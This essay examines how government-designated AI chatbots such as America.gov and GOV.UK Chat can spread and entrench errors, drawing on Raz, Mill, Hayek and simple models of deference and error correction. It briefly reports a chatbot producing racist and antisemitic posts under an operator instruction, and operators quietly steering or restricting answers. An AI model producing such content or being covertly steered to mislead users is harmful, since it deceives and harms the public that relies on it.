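# Epistemic risks when governments designate AI systems as authoritative truth sources

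## What it means for a government to designate an AI system as a source of truth

Governments have begun to offer AI chatbots that citizens can use to look up facts, and some have written rules on what a truthful AI system is. The US government launched its chatbot, America.gov, on 29 September 2026. When asked that day about widespread voter fraud in the 2020 presidential election, the chatbot replied that official assessments "did not find fraud at a scale that changed the outcome". A day later, it answered the same question with "I do not provide political commentary or analysis of past elections." The White House did not immediately say whether anyone had altered the settings, according to The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026).

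A citizen who asked only on 30 September had no sign that the government's answer had been different the day before. If the answer had been in a printed leaflet or on a web page, somebody could have compared the old version with the new one.

Designation means any act by which a government gives an AI system standing as a source of fact. An official AI system is one that answers factual questions under a government's name or with its endorsement.

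### Five degrees of designation

People consult chatbots about public matters whether or not a government does anything. Someone who has just lost a job and wants to know about unemployment pay now often reads a confident paragraph from ChatGPT or a rival, as Governing points out, and in effect the policy becomes whatever the system can most easily retrieve. Designation comes on top of that habit, and it comes in degrees:

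1. A government links to a commercial chatbot. In February 2026 the US nutrition site realfood.gov told visitors to "Use Grok to get real answers about real food", Grok being the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.
2. A government runs its own chatbot. Besides America.gov there is Britain's GOV.UK Chat, and Singapore was testing one in August 2026.
3. A government requires people to use a chatbot in offices or schools. An education ministry might, for instance, tell teachers to settle factual questions with the state's system.
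4. A government sets truthfulness conditions for the models it buys, as the United States did in a 2025 executive order against "woke" AI.
5. A government penalises statements that its checker calls false. Indian rules of 2023, which the Bombay High Court struck down in 2024, would have cost online platforms their legal protection over posts that a state fact-checking unit had marked as false.

A government that links to an AI system lends its standing to answers it does not write, even though linking looks like the mildest of these designations. Government Executive's *Trump’s nutrition website directs users to Elon Musk’s Grok* (2026) reports that after reporters asked about the link, the site replaced the word "Grok" with "AI" but still sent people to grok.com. A White House official said that people were free to use any model and called Grok "an approved government tool". The departments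 concerned did not say what safeguards kept its answers accurate. Meanwhile, STAT News' *We tested the government’s official new AI nutrition tool* reports that a senior Food and Drug Administration official was promoting the tool to parents. Mullin (2026), in *RFK Jr. Says Americans Need More Protein. His Grok-Powered Food Website Disagrees*, found that some of Grok's advice contradicted the dietary guidelines that the site existed to publicise. This is embarrassing for the government, but it arguably helps readers by giving them a second opinion.

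When a government runs a chatbot, the answers are closer to its own publications, but the chatbot need not replace other channels. Singapore's agencies said theirs does not replace helplines or public-facing officers, according to CNA's *Singapore government beta testing new chatbot to make official information more accessible* (2026).

Compulsion can also be indirect. Robles (2026) reports in *White House launches AI-powered ‘America.gov’ digital front door* that an executive order requires US agencies to integrate many of their services with America.gov. According to the site, people will be able to complete forms, applications and renewals there by early 2027. If other ways of getting a benefit become scarce, citizens will end up using the chatbot even though no rule requires it.

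Unlike the rest, purchasing conditions and penalties affect people who never open an official chatbot. A company that sells the same model to everyone may change it for all users to meet one government's condition. Because a penalty falls on the speaker, it also discourages people from pointing out the checker's errors. India's unit used human staff, but a similar rule could rely on an AI system's verdicts. Asmolov (2026), in *Fact-checking in the multipolar AI order*, describes how government-controlled fact-checking platforms already help authoritarian states discredit criticism and justify repressive laws. He thinks generative AI is likely to strengthen this trend.

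### How an official chatbot produces an answer

People can change the result at several points between a citizen's question and the AI system's reply. These points differ considerably in who can make changes and how much an outsider can see.

The earliest influence on an AI system's answers is its training text. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and it picks up the claims and slants that are common in that writing. The company chooses the text, but anyone able to fill the web with pages or keep pages off it also shapes it indirectly. Models trained on censored writing may therefore reproduce a state's narratives, as Asmolov notes. Outsiders see little of this, because the makers of the leading commercial models do not publish what they train on. Users may not even know which model they are dealing with. America.gov does not prominently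 name its models, according to *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website* (Scribner, 2026). *Google is a technology partner for the launch of America.gov* (Kelly, 2026) announced the use of Google's Gemini, and the government's chief design officer also named Grok.

The company then trains the model further on the answers it wants. People write good replies, or compare two replies and mark the better one, and the training makes the preferred kind of reply more likely. The company controls this stage, although a large customer can ask for a version trained to its own preferences. An outsider could detect a change only by asking the same questions before and after it and comparing the replies. The method has a drawback for official facts, because they change and retraining is slow. The British government's account of its trials, *GOV.UK Chat*, gives the frequent changes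 to GOV.UK's content as the reason for fetching documents instead.

The operator also gives the chatbot a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users normally cannot see. It is the easiest part to change, because editing a line of ordinary English changes the chatbot's behaviour for every user. After Grok produced racist and antisemitic posts in 2025, xAI removed an instruction telling it to be "politically incorrect", according to Government Executive. Unless the operator publishes the prompt, outsiders have to infer it from the chatbot's answers. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020*, Lotz (2026) asked America.gov about its guardrails, and it replied, "I cannot share or reconstruct internal instructions."

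Official systems rely mainly on retrieval. The software searches a chosen collection of documents for passages relevant to the question, and the model writes its answer from them. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes this method as central to the British system. According to DSIT's *GOV.UK Chat*, the technology department's published record of the tool, the system uses only GOV.UK content and instructs the model to ignore its earlier training. The model cannot fully follow that instruction, because it relies on its training to interpret the passages and select what matters in them. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* reproduces a March 2026 answer in which the government told the House of Lords that the tool's answers come exclusively from published GOV.UK guidance. America.gov makes a similar promise, with links to the original sources.

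The officials who edit the pages, the people who decide which sites belong to the collection, and the engineers who tune the search can therefore all change an answer without touching the model. Page edits are the most visible of these changes because anyone can compare a page with an archived copy, whereas the tuning of the search is invisible. The page editors are also not always independent of the subject. *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* (Gounder, 2026) observed that the chatbot's health answers cite agencies run by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. New wording on those agencies' pages can therefore end up in the chatbot's answers. Agencies have noticed that AI tools now read their pages too. *VA plans further VA.gov updates as it looks to expand AI integration* (Dille, 2026) reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs is working with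 America.gov to shape how these tools interact with its website.

Filters check the user's question or the draft answer and block what the operator does not want. Preventing abuse is a legitimate use. The GOV.UK team built its safeguards with the government's AI Security Institute and with Anthropic, whose model Claude the chatbot uses, and the system withstood 508 deliberate attempts to make it misbehave, according to The Register's *GOV.UK chatbot gets smarter but slower as LLMs improve*. But such filters can also block a topic, and the user sees only the refusal, not the rule behind it.

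Finally, America.gov may store an answer for up to two hours and give it to later users, even if the settings that produced it have since changed. Answers also vary by chance, because a model picks its words partly at random. On 30 September, colleagues of Lotz in different places asked the same election question, and some got answers while others got refusals. David Nesting, a former federal technology official, told her that chance can determine whether a model answers a question on the edge of what it treats as political. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs an AI evaluation foundation, said the cause could be chance or guardrails that bend answers towards the president's wishes. Nobody could tell which without access to the configuration. Whether an answer changes or stays the same is therefore only weak evidence of whether anyone changed the system.

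### Four steps of error correction

In error correction, people notice a false statement, report it, get it accepted as false, and replace it. The false statement might be a wrong deadline that a chatbot gives for a benefit claim.

Someone must notice a chatbot's error before it can be corrected. That requires either a second source or a painful consequence, such as a rejected claim, because the chatbot states errors as confidently as facts. *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2024) describes a hallucination as incorrect information that the system presents as fact. In response, the design included an element labelled "Check this answer". Links to sources also help people check answers, provided they click on them.

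A person who notices an error must then tell someone who can correct it. *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that America.gov lets users rate a reply and advises them to double-check important information. A rating reaches the operator, but on its own it does not explain what was wrong, and other users learn nothing from it. When someone wrote to a newspaper about an error in a leaflet, the published letter at least informed other readers.

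Power matters most at the acceptance step, when an official with authority over the answer has to agree that it is false. This is easy when the error is a wrong deadline and much harder when it is a claim the minister has made in public. Replacement then means changing the page, the search index and any stored copies, and it should also include reaching the people who acted on the old answer. A newspaper can print a correction for the same readers who saw the mistake, but a chatbot answers in private, and America.gov needs no account, so its operator may have no way to find the people who received the wrong answer.

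An error is corrected only if it gets through every step, so the rates multiply. Suppose people notice half of all errors and report one in five of those they notice, and officials accept and replace four in five of those reported. Then only 8 per cent of all errors are corrected (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8). These figures are invented, but they show why a small loss of attention at the first step can cancel out careful work at later ones.

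### Three risks that need different remedies

People who argue about official chatbots often conflate three problems. The system may be wrong by accident, because it hallucinates or relies on an outdated page. Someone may steer its answers on purpose. Or people may stop checking its answers, whether or not they are accurate.

Accidental error is the most familiar problem and the easiest to measure, because testers can ask the system questions with known answers and count the mistakes. A steered system can pass the same test, because whoever steers it needs to control only a handful of subjects and has no reason to falsify routine facts such as passport fees. At its worst, steering becomes capture, in which the people whose claims a source is meant to check control the source or its standards. A chatbot that draws only on government pages is exposed to capture by design whenever a question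 concerns the government's own conduct, but this exposure doesn't prove that capture has occurred. ABC News' *Trump touts America.gov, but government-sourced AI answers undercut many statements* (2026) documents that America.gov contradicted the president on several subjects on its launch day, including climate change and a third term. It did so because the official record contradicted him.

Deference is people's habit of adopting a source's answer in place of their own judgement, without checking it. Much of it is sensible, since hardly anyone can verify a tax threshold from first principles. It becomes a risk when so many people defer that nobody notices a mistake. It also makes the other two risks worse, because accidental errors last longer and people who steer the system's answers gain more by doing so. More accurate models do not solve this problem, and could make it worse by giving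 people fewer reasons to check.

### Why an accurate system can still weaken correction

The accuracy of GOV.UK Chat rose from 76 to 90 per cent over two public pilots, according to The Register. This helps the people asking, but a small calculation shows that accuracy can rise without helping a society find its remaining mistakes.

Suppose a hundred people look up the same fact in a hundred different sources, each right 80 per cent of the time, with unrelated mistakes. About twenty people will get the wrong answer, and when they compare notes they will see that they disagree. If they all instead use one chatbot that is right 90 per cent of the time and gives everyone the same answer, the average person is better informed, but on one question in ten all hundred are wrong and there is no disagreement to suggest a mistake. This is a shared error, a mistake that many people make because they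 rely on the same source. The contrast is milder in practice because real newspapers and websites copy from one another.

Reduced checking has a similar effect even without a single source. If 10 per cent of answers are wrong and readers catch 60 per cent of the mistakes, 4 per cent of answers stay wrong. If only 5 per cent of answers are wrong but readers check less and catch just 10 per cent of the mistakes, 4.5 per cent stay wrong.

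An average accuracy score also does not show which questions a system gets wrong. Most questions to a government chatbot concern forms, fees and deadlines, so a system can score well overall while failing on the few questions where officials have a stake in the answer. Refusals do not count as errors, so a chatbot that declines to discuss an election may score higher for accuracy, even though citizens have lost a way to check a politician's claims against the record.

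Centralisation does have one advantage for correcting errors. When officials fix a wrong page on GOV.UK, the chatbot can use the new text to answer everyone who asks afterwards, whereas a hundred separate publishers would each have to find and fix their own copy.

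## The arguments for and against one official source

Someone who needs the deadline for a tax return will usually do better by asking the tax authority than by reading the statute. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz, in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), made comparisons of this kind the test of legitimate authority. His argument is about instructions, and runs roughly as follows:

1. People have reasons for acting, such as the wish to avoid a fine, before any authority tells them what to do.
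2. On some matters they act on those reasons better if they follow an authority than if they judge for themselves.
3. On some matters it is more important to get the right result than to decide unaided.
4. Where both conditions hold, the authority is legitimate for them, and they should let its instruction replace their own weighing of the reasons.

Raz called the comparison in the second premise the normal justification thesis. The replacement of one's own reasons is called pre-emption, and a small calculation supports it. Suppose a tax office answers 99 in 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a citizen working alone answers 80 in 100 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. When the two disagree, the office is right about 96 per cent of the time, so a citizen who overrules it on a hunch will nearly always be wrong.

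Linda Zagzebski extended the argument from action to belief in a 2012 book, which Baril reviews in *Epistemic Authority*. Zagzebski argues that people cannot avoid trusting their own eyes and memory, and since other people have much the same faculties, consistency requires some trust in them too. Some of those people are more reliable on a given subject, and a careful person should let such an expert's belief replace her own, provided she judges that the result will hold up better under her own later reflection. Zagzebski counts thermometers and GPS devices as authorities in this sense, so a sufficiently reliable chatbot could presumably qualify. But when people believe something because somebody told them, she requires trust in the speaker's sincerity as well as accuracy. Sincerity is not a concern with a thermometer, but a chatbot has an operator who can write its instructions and may have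 something to gain.

Baril doubts that self-trust justifies trust in others. If I trust my own faculties only because doubting them would cause me inner conflict, that gives me no reason to trust yours. This objection matters less for a chatbot, because testers can measure its accuracy directly. She also objects that in moral and religious matters, working out one's own reasons may be part of living well, though few people feel that way about routine facts such as filing dates.

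Pre-emption itself is more open to objection. Christoph Jäger argues in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) that replacing all one's earlier reasons with the authority's word has problematic results. Suppose a claimant has a letter from the benefits office giving one deadline, and the official chatbot gives a later one. If she lets the chatbot's answer replace her other reasons, she will disregard the letter, whereas treating the answer as one more piece of evidence would give her a reason to telephone the office. In the tax office calculation, about 4 per cent of the disagreements are the office's own mistakes, and people who always replace their own reasons with the office's answer will not report them.

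Raz gave a partial answer in earlier work by distinguishing large mistakes from clear ones. A long sum can be wrong by thousands without anyone noticing until they redo it, but a fraction in the total of a column of whole numbers is obviously wrong at a glance. People can defer and still catch clear mistakes, but they can't catch a chatbot's wrong deadline this way because it looks exactly like a right one.

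### One citizen and the whole public

Raz's test compares one person's results with and without the authority, assuming everyone else behaves the same. An official chatbot could pass this test for every citizen and still leave the public worse off, because people's checking also helps others. Someone who spends an hour verifying an answer about housing support gains little herself, but if she finds and reports a mistake, thousands of other claimants avoid it. Once the chatbot is good enough, everyone sensibly stops checking, and the public loses those reports even though each person is right more often. Mathematical models can show when this loss outweighs the individual gains.

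A follower of Raz can reply that citizens' reasons include keeping public mistakes fixable, so someone who never checks is not acting well on her reasons. That is true, but each person has only a weak reason to check, because her own check will almost never determine whether a mistake gets fixed. A government that designates a system, however, chooses for everyone at once. It therefore has to compare how the whole public fares with and without the designation, which it cannot do by counting satisfied users.

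People must also be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. Placani criticises Raz's account on the basis of this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. How hard the condition is to meet with a chatbot depends on the question. A parent who follows its advice on a school application learns within months whether the advice was sound. A citizen who asks it whether the government has kept its promises may never find out whether the answer was right, and the chatbot's good record on school applications is little evidence that it was.

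Raz's critics also object that his test leaves out democracy. Scott Hershovitz argues in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that the normal justification thesis is an inadequate test for political authorities. Rondel (2012) argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that Raz cannot convincingly explain where democratic authority comes from. Only part of this objection applies to factual questions, because a vote that can make a law binding cannot make a statement about a vaccine true. Citizens can still reasonably claim a say in who chooses an official chatbot's documents and how they can challenge its answers.

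### Who pays for civic information

Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and the supplier cannot easily exclude people who have not paid. Reliable civic information nearly fits this definition. Working out which carers qualify for an allowance takes effort, but once somebody publishes the answer, a rival can copy it in seconds. A well-informed voter also helps neighbours who never looked anything up. Firms cannot charge for most of this value, so they produce too little reliable information and are likely to neglect small or poor groups first. The state should therefore pay for more of it.

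The premise about markets still applies even though commercial chatbots now answer civic questions for free. The companies behind them mostly deliver information that somebody else paid to produce, including government pages and newspaper reporting, and that information still needs funding.

The argument for one official source is weakest where it moves from the government paying for information to the government answering questions itself. A government can pay for weather observations and let many forecasters use the same readings. It could also publish its rules in a form that any chatbot can retrieve, and fund broadcasters or universities at arm's length to cover other subjects. Even John Stuart Mill, whom opponents of official truth like to quote, wanted the state to be a central store of information. In *On Liberty* (1859) he recommended spreading power as widely as efficiency allows,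 together with the "greatest possible centralisation of information, and diffusion of it from the centre". He thought the harm began when the state substituted its own activity for that of individuals.

Defenders of a government chatbot can reply that publishing the rules has never been enough. The people who most need to know a rule often cannot find the page or follow its wording, and if a company's chatbot gets the rule wrong, the company may owe them nothing. Voters can at least hold ministers responsible for the government's own system. This is a good argument for offering an official chatbot alongside other sources. Offering one would be less worthwhile if the free service drew readers and donations away from advice charities and local newspapers, whose staff are among the people who notice when the official answer is wrong.

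### A country's own AI

Another argument for official systems is that the alternatives may come from foreign firms. If citizens get more and more of their facts from a few AI systems that foreign firms train and instruct, then people whom the country's voters cannot remove have a large influence on what its public believes. On this view, a political community should be able to govern its own public knowledge, so the state needs its own AI system.

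Asmolov defines AI sovereignty as a state's control over the development, data and cultural orientation of AI within its borders, and epistemic sovereignty as the authority to define and legitimise knowledge within a political community. Democracies and autocracies want such control for different purposes. In the wider debate about digital sovereignty, democratic governments stress users' autonomy and limits on large technology companies, while authoritarian ones stress foreign interference and threats to the regime. The BRICS group of emerging economies has called for sovereign national AI models.

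The worry about foreign influence is reasonable. The Chinese model DeepSeek avoids sensitive questions about Chinese politics, and a user in Brazil or Kenya may meet the same refusals. But it does not follow that the government should own the alternative. A country also governs itself through its courts, universities, press and opposition parties, and a model controlled by ministers could leave all of these with less influence than a foreign model did.

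Asmolov objects that national models would produce incompatible truths and, in authoritarian states, build official narratives into fact-checking. The first effect may be less harmful than he suggests. When two models give different answers, people are at least alerted to a possible mistake, provided they can consult both. A national model gives them another answer to compare if it joins an open market, but leaves them with fewer if it replaces banned foreign models. Asmolov could fairly respond that people may not compare the answers even when they can. He describes how each side in recent wars has had its own fact-checking ecosystem, which helps audiences dismiss the other side's claims.

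The argument for sovereignty is easier to accept where foreign models simply lack information. A small country whose laws and language barely appear in training text has good reason to pay for better coverage, and it can do so without deciding any disputed question.

### Mill on infallibility and forgotten reasons

Mill's case against official truth in *On Liberty* has two branches. One deals with the possibility that the approved opinion is false:

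1. Anyone who stops others from hearing an opinion decides the question for them.
2. Governments are fallible, however certain they feel.
3. People have good grounds for relying on a belief only if others are free to refute it and have failed.
4. A government that silences an opinion therefore assumes its own infallibility, and it destroys the grounds for trusting the view it protects.

Mill anticipated the objection that governments must act on uncertain beliefs all the time, as when they levy taxes or go to war. He answered that acting on a belief that has survived open challenge is very different from assuming a belief is true in order to forbid challenges to it. He also did not think that wise and decent rulers solved the problem, since Marcus Aurelius, whom he considered about as good and enlightened as a ruler could be, persecuted the Christians.

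Mill's argument against silencing opinions applies fully to penalties on speech, such as those in India's 2023 rules. It also applies to a purchasing condition that leads a company to remove a view from the model it sells to everyone. But a government that only runs a chatbot silences nobody. People who quote Mill against official chatbots in general must also assume that citizens will stop looking elsewhere, which only evidence about how people behave can establish.

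Mill's other argument assumes that the official view is true, and it doesn't depend on coercion. People who never hear objections to a belief come to hold it as a "dead dogma". They forget the reasons for it and eventually much of its meaning, and they may then abandon it at the first plausible objection. Someone whose only reason to think a vaccine is safe is the official chatbot's answer has little to say when a friend cites a frightening statistic.

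Mill argued that a society needs open dissent to keep its experts reliable, even if most people trust those experts to know the reasons for a belief and answer objections to it. He reasoned that experts cannot answer objections that nobody voices, and that the public cannot know an answer is satisfactory unless the objectors have a chance to say why it is not.

There is a better reply to Mill now than there was in 1859. No one can master the reasons behind more than a tiny share of their beliefs, but a chatbot, unlike a leaflet, can explain the evidence and the objections for as long as the user keeps asking. Mill doubted that second-hand objections had much force, and wanted people to hear them from those who believed them and would defend them in earnest. Proposals for AI that presents several viewpoints depend partly on whether he was wrong about that.

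### Hayek on local knowledge

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued against central economic planning in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He reasoned that much useful knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place, that individuals hold it in scattered and often contradictory pieces, and that it changes daily. A central board cannot get this knowledge from statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things whose differences matter. He concluded that the people on the spot should make the decisions, using prices to learn what they need to know about everyone else. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and users economise, though hardly any of them need to know why it rose.

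Hayek's argument against central planning applies poorly to facts in general, though opponents of official AI sometimes extend it that far. A planner takes decisions away from people, while a chatbot leaves the decision with the person who asked. Hayek also conceded that well-chosen experts may be best placed to command scientific knowledge, though he added that the difficulty then lies in choosing them. His argument gives little reason to prefer a crowd to a good panel of experts on whether a drug lowers blood pressure.

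The argument against one official source has more force on matters that look purely administrative. An agency may promise on its official page to decide claims within ten days, while claimants and counter staff know that it takes six weeks. A chatbot that retrieves only official pages will repeat the ten-day figure.

A modern planner could answer that a chatbot also gathers dispersed knowledge. If thousands of people ask the same question about a form, the operator quickly learns that the form is confusing. This is a real advantage over a printed leaflet, which gives a ministry no such feedback. However, only the operator sees the pattern, and the operator can ignore it, whereas a change in the price of tin reaches everyone who trades tin.

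### Anderson on democracy as experiment

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson assesses three explanations of how democracies might reach good decisions in *The Epistemology of Democracy* (2012). Condorcet's jury theorem says that if voters judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. The "diversity trumps ability" theorem gives conditions under which a varied group of problem-solvers outperforms a group of the best individual problem-solvers, because the best tend to get stuck in the same places. Anderson prefers the American philosopher John Dewey's model, which treats a policy as an experiment. People with different experiences report a problem, discuss remedies and try one. The government then learns from elections and protests how well it worked.

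This suggests an argument against a single official source. A policy affects people unevenly, so those harmed by its mistakes often learn of them first. A democracy can correct those mistakes only if these people's experience can count as evidence against the official account. A source that presents the official account as settled makes this harder. Anderson illustrates the general point with community forestry groups in South Asia, which learned less than they could have because they suppressed women's participation.

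An official source can help such experiments too. To judge whether a jobs programme worked, citizens need employment figures that most of them accept. If every party brings its own figures, the government learns very little about the programme from an election. Anderson's account is therefore compatible with official measurement, but it counts against a system that withholds disappointing results or treats a claimant's contrary experience as her error.

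### When the government is the subject

Courts have long followed the rule that nobody may judge their own case. A similar argument applies to information. A source can serve as an independent check on someone's claims only if that person does not control its answers. Governments make claims about their own record, want voters to believe them, and control what an official chatbot answers. The chatbot therefore cannot serve as an independent check on the government that runs it, even if it answers questions about passports well.

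However, governments also pay for statistics offices and auditors whose findings regularly embarrass ministers. Legal protection and professional habit give these bodies considerable independence, and a chatbot that draws on their work can pass on some of the benefit to its users. America.gov contradicted the president on its launch day because it drew on work of this kind.

A law that protects a statistician's table does not protect what a chatbot says about it. The operator can leave the table unchanged and instruct the chatbot to avoid the subject. Outsiders often cannot tell whether an operator has done this, as with America.gov's changed answer on the 2020 election. Citizens should therefore treat an official chatbot's answer that goes against the government as good evidence, much like an admission in court, and give far less weight to one that clears the government.

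Companies that sell chatbots also have reasons to please ministers if they hope for government contracts or fear regulation. Citizens are safer with several sources whose owners have different interests than with any single source presented as neutral.

### Tax deadlines and disputed facts

Few of the objections apply to a tax deadline. The government sets it, so a crowd has no independent evidence to pool, and officials gain little by misstating the date. Mill exempted mathematics from his demand for debate because all the argument there is on one side, and the same is true of a filing date. But the chatbot only reports the rule. If it gives the wrong date, the statute normally still applies and the citizen may be fined.

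Service information could be defined as facts that meet three conditions: the government itself sets or records them, they leave little to interpret, and anyone who acts on a misstatement of them soon notices the error. In these arguments, a fact is contested when people outside government can weigh the evidence themselves and either disagree about it or have reason to suspect the officials' motives. An example is whether a rise in the minimum wage reduced employment.

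Powerful people sometimes dispute a question even when the evidence strongly favors one answer, as they do with the 2020 US election. If an official system left out every disputed question, a politician could remove an inconvenient fact from it by denying the fact. The government's stake in the answer is a better reason for caution. It calls for more outside checking, but may not require leaving the question out.

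A single subject can also include both service questions and politically disputed ones. "What is the income tax threshold?" is a service question, but "Has the government raised income tax?" is disputed, because freezing a threshold while wages rise makes people pay more without any change in the rates, and ministers and their opponents describe this differently. Questions about eligibility for a benefit fall in between. The rules are public, but they often use words such as "reasonable" that an official has to interpret, and the treasury saves money whenever someone who qualifies does not apply.

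Mill similarly feared that state examinations would give governments improper influence over opinion. He proposed that on religion, politics and other disputed topics, examiners should ask only what people believe, who believes it and on what grounds. An official chatbot could follow the same rule, stating deadlines on the government's authority and attributing disputed claims to the people who make them. The operator would still have to decide which disputes to mention, and listing opposing views can make a baseless claim look respectable. Users also get the tax threshold and the verdict on tax policy in the same confident tone, with no sign of where the government has started judging its own policy.

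## Models of how a shared source spreads errors and how they get corrected

Mathematical models can show when a source that helps each citizen makes the public as a whole worse at settling questions or finding mistakes. Most of these models describe juries, scientists or employers, so for each result it matters which assumption produces it and whether a government's endorsement would make that assumption more realistic.

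### The jury theorem with a shared adviser

Anderson discusses the jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. In the theorem's simplest form, each voter has the same probability p of being right, and the voters' mistakes are independent. The majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows if p is above one half, but larger groups do worse if p is below one half.

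Independence means that, given the true answer, knowing that one member is mistaken doesn't help predict whether another is. Two people who rely on the same faulty leaflet violate this condition.

In a hypothetical group of eleven people, each person has a 70 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, and the majority is right about 92 per cent of the time. If all eleven instead adopt the answer of a chatbot that is right 90 per cent of the time, each person becomes more accurate, but the majority becomes slightly less accurate because all eleven votes now depend on a single judgement. The loss is greater in larger groups. A majority of 25 independent people would be right about 98 per cent of the time, while a majority of 25 million people who all follow the chatbot would still be right 90 per cent of the time.

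This loss matters when people decide something together, such as whether a government's record earns it another term, because the outcome then depends on the majority. When eleven people each apply for a benefit, nobody counts votes, and the chatbot is plainly an improvement.

Real citizens also share newspapers and rumours, so their mistakes were never fully independent. Suppose that on four questions in five each person has an 80 per cent chance of being right, but on the fifth a widespread rumour cuts that chance to 30 per cent. The average person is still right 70 per cent of the time. A majority vote among a very large group, however, is right on only 80 per cent of questions, and people would do better to follow the chatbot. Anyone who cites Condorcet against an official AI system therefore has to show that people's mistakes were reasonably independent before the system arrived.

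### How much deference a majority can absorb

In practice only some people will defer. Suppose a share d of a very large public adopts the chatbot's answer, and the rest judge independently and are right with probability p, which is above one half. When the chatbot is right, so is the majority. When it is wrong, everyone who defers is wrong too, and the share of the public with the right answer is (1 − d)p. The majority overrules the mistake only if this share exceeds one half:

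(1 − d)p > 1/2, which means d < 1 − 1/(2p).

If people who answer independently are right 70 per cent of the time, the majority can overrule a chatbot's error only while fewer than about 29 per cent of people defer to it. The limit rises to 44 per cent if independent people are right 90 per cent of the time, and to 50 per cent if they are never wrong. On a hard question, where they are right only 55 per cent of the time, the limit is 9 per cent. Hard questions are also the ones on which an individual gains most from asking the chatbot.

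The majority's accuracy drops abruptly at the limit. With p at 0.7, raising deference from 10 to 25 per cent does not reduce the majority's accuracy, but raising it to 35 per cent leaves the majority unable to correct any of the chatbot's mistakes. If questions were equally difficult, a government that tracked the majority's accuracy as its chatbot became popular would see no gradual decline to warn it.

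Government endorsement could raise d, though only experiments can establish by how much. It could also move people from several commercial chatbots to one official system. If the commercial systems make different mistakes, their users won't all make the same ones, so the same amount of deference does less damage. But the formula only counts how many people hold each view, and one person with a copy of the statute can get a wrong deadline corrected without persuading a majority.

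### How long an error lasts

For most official mistakes, then, it matters more how many people are checking than how many people are right. Another illustration shows how the number of checkers affects the time an error survives. Suppose c people check an answer, and in each period (a week, say) each independently has a chance q of noticing the mistake. If at least one person notices, the operator corrects it that period with chance a. The chance that nobody notices is (1 − q)^c, so the chance of a correction in any period is a(1 − (1 − q)^c). The error's expected life is one divided by that chance:

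expected life = 1 / (a(1 − (1 − q)^c)).

If q is 0.05 and a is 0.5, an error lasts on average about 2 periods with 200 checkers, 3 with 20, and 20 with 2. Going from 200 checkers to 20 therefore adds only about one period, but going from 20 to 2 makes errors last more than six times as long.

The formula also supports an argument for a single source. If ten separate advice sites have two checkers each, a mistake on any of them lasts about 20 periods. If a government merges the sites and all 20 checkers move to the new one, a mistake there lasts about 3 periods. Everyone sees the same wrong answer, but for a much shorter time. The merger makes errors last longer only if it discourages so many people from checking that fewer than two checkers remain. A well-known official system might attract more scrutiny than the sites it replaced.

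However many people check, an error's expected life cannot fall below 1/a, so extra checkers cannot make up for an operator unwilling to correct errors. If an answer protects a minister and a drops to 0.05, an error lasts about 31 periods on average with 20 checkers, and at least 20 with any number. Encouraging more people to check therefore does little about capture, which reduces a, whereas deference reduces c. Endorsement can raise a, because a government can oblige its operator to answer error reports within a fixed time, which a company need not do. It can also lower a, because officials may have more reason than a company to ignore a report.

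The calculation assumes that every checker can see the mistake. That is true of a web page but less true of a chatbot, whose answers vary with the wording of the question and partly by chance. The calculation also ends when the operator corrects the answer, though people who have already heard the wrong one may keep repeating it. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman 2025) describes a model by LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor in which only people who have picked up a false claim accept and share its correction, so the correction spreads less widely than the claim did.

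### When people follow the first answer they hear

People can lose their independence even if they reason carefully, for example through what economists call an information cascade. In Zollman's example, a bag contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns drawing three marbles in private and announcing which colour they think is more common. The fourth person draws two blue and one red, but the three people before her have all said "red".

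The first person to say "red" must have drawn at least two red marbles. Combined with the next speaker's own draw of one red and two blue, that makes the count either level or four to two in favour of red, so she already has reason to say "red". The second announcement adds a little to the case for red, and the third adds almost nothing, since that person would have said "red" whatever he drew. She says "red", and so does everyone after her. The group can end up wrong even if all the draws combined pointed to blue.

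An official answer could serve as the first announcement. Suppose a chatbot tells people that a form takes ten minutes. Someone who needs an hour may assume she is slow and say nothing, and the next person hears no complaints and reasons the same way. The operator could avoid this by showing people the official estimate only after asking how long they took.

A cascade requires each person's own evidence to be weak compared with what they have heard. Zollman notes that if some people can receive evidence strong enough to outweigh any amount of agreement, the group eventually reaches the right answer. A rejected claim is that strong, but one shopkeeper's experience of a higher minimum wage isn't. Endorsement makes cascades more likely to the extent that people give an official answer more weight, because people then need stronger private evidence to contradict it. In laboratory versions of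 the game, groups largely behaved as the theory predicts, but some participants trusted their own draw over the announcements, which gave useful information to the people after them.

### Why better-connected researchers can be less reliable

People in a cascade hide their own evidence by copying others. Sharing evidence fully can cause a different problem. Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* shows this with four imaginary medical researchers, who put the probability that a new treatment beats the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one.

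The new treatment is in fact better, but both tests happen to come out slightly against it. Each result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Once the four researchers share both results, their estimates fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody now thinks the new treatment is better, so nobody tests it again. The mistake is permanent because work on the old treatment provides no evidence about the new one. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her estimate would have stayed at about 0.56 and she would have run another test. Two misleading results in a row occur 16 per cent of the time.

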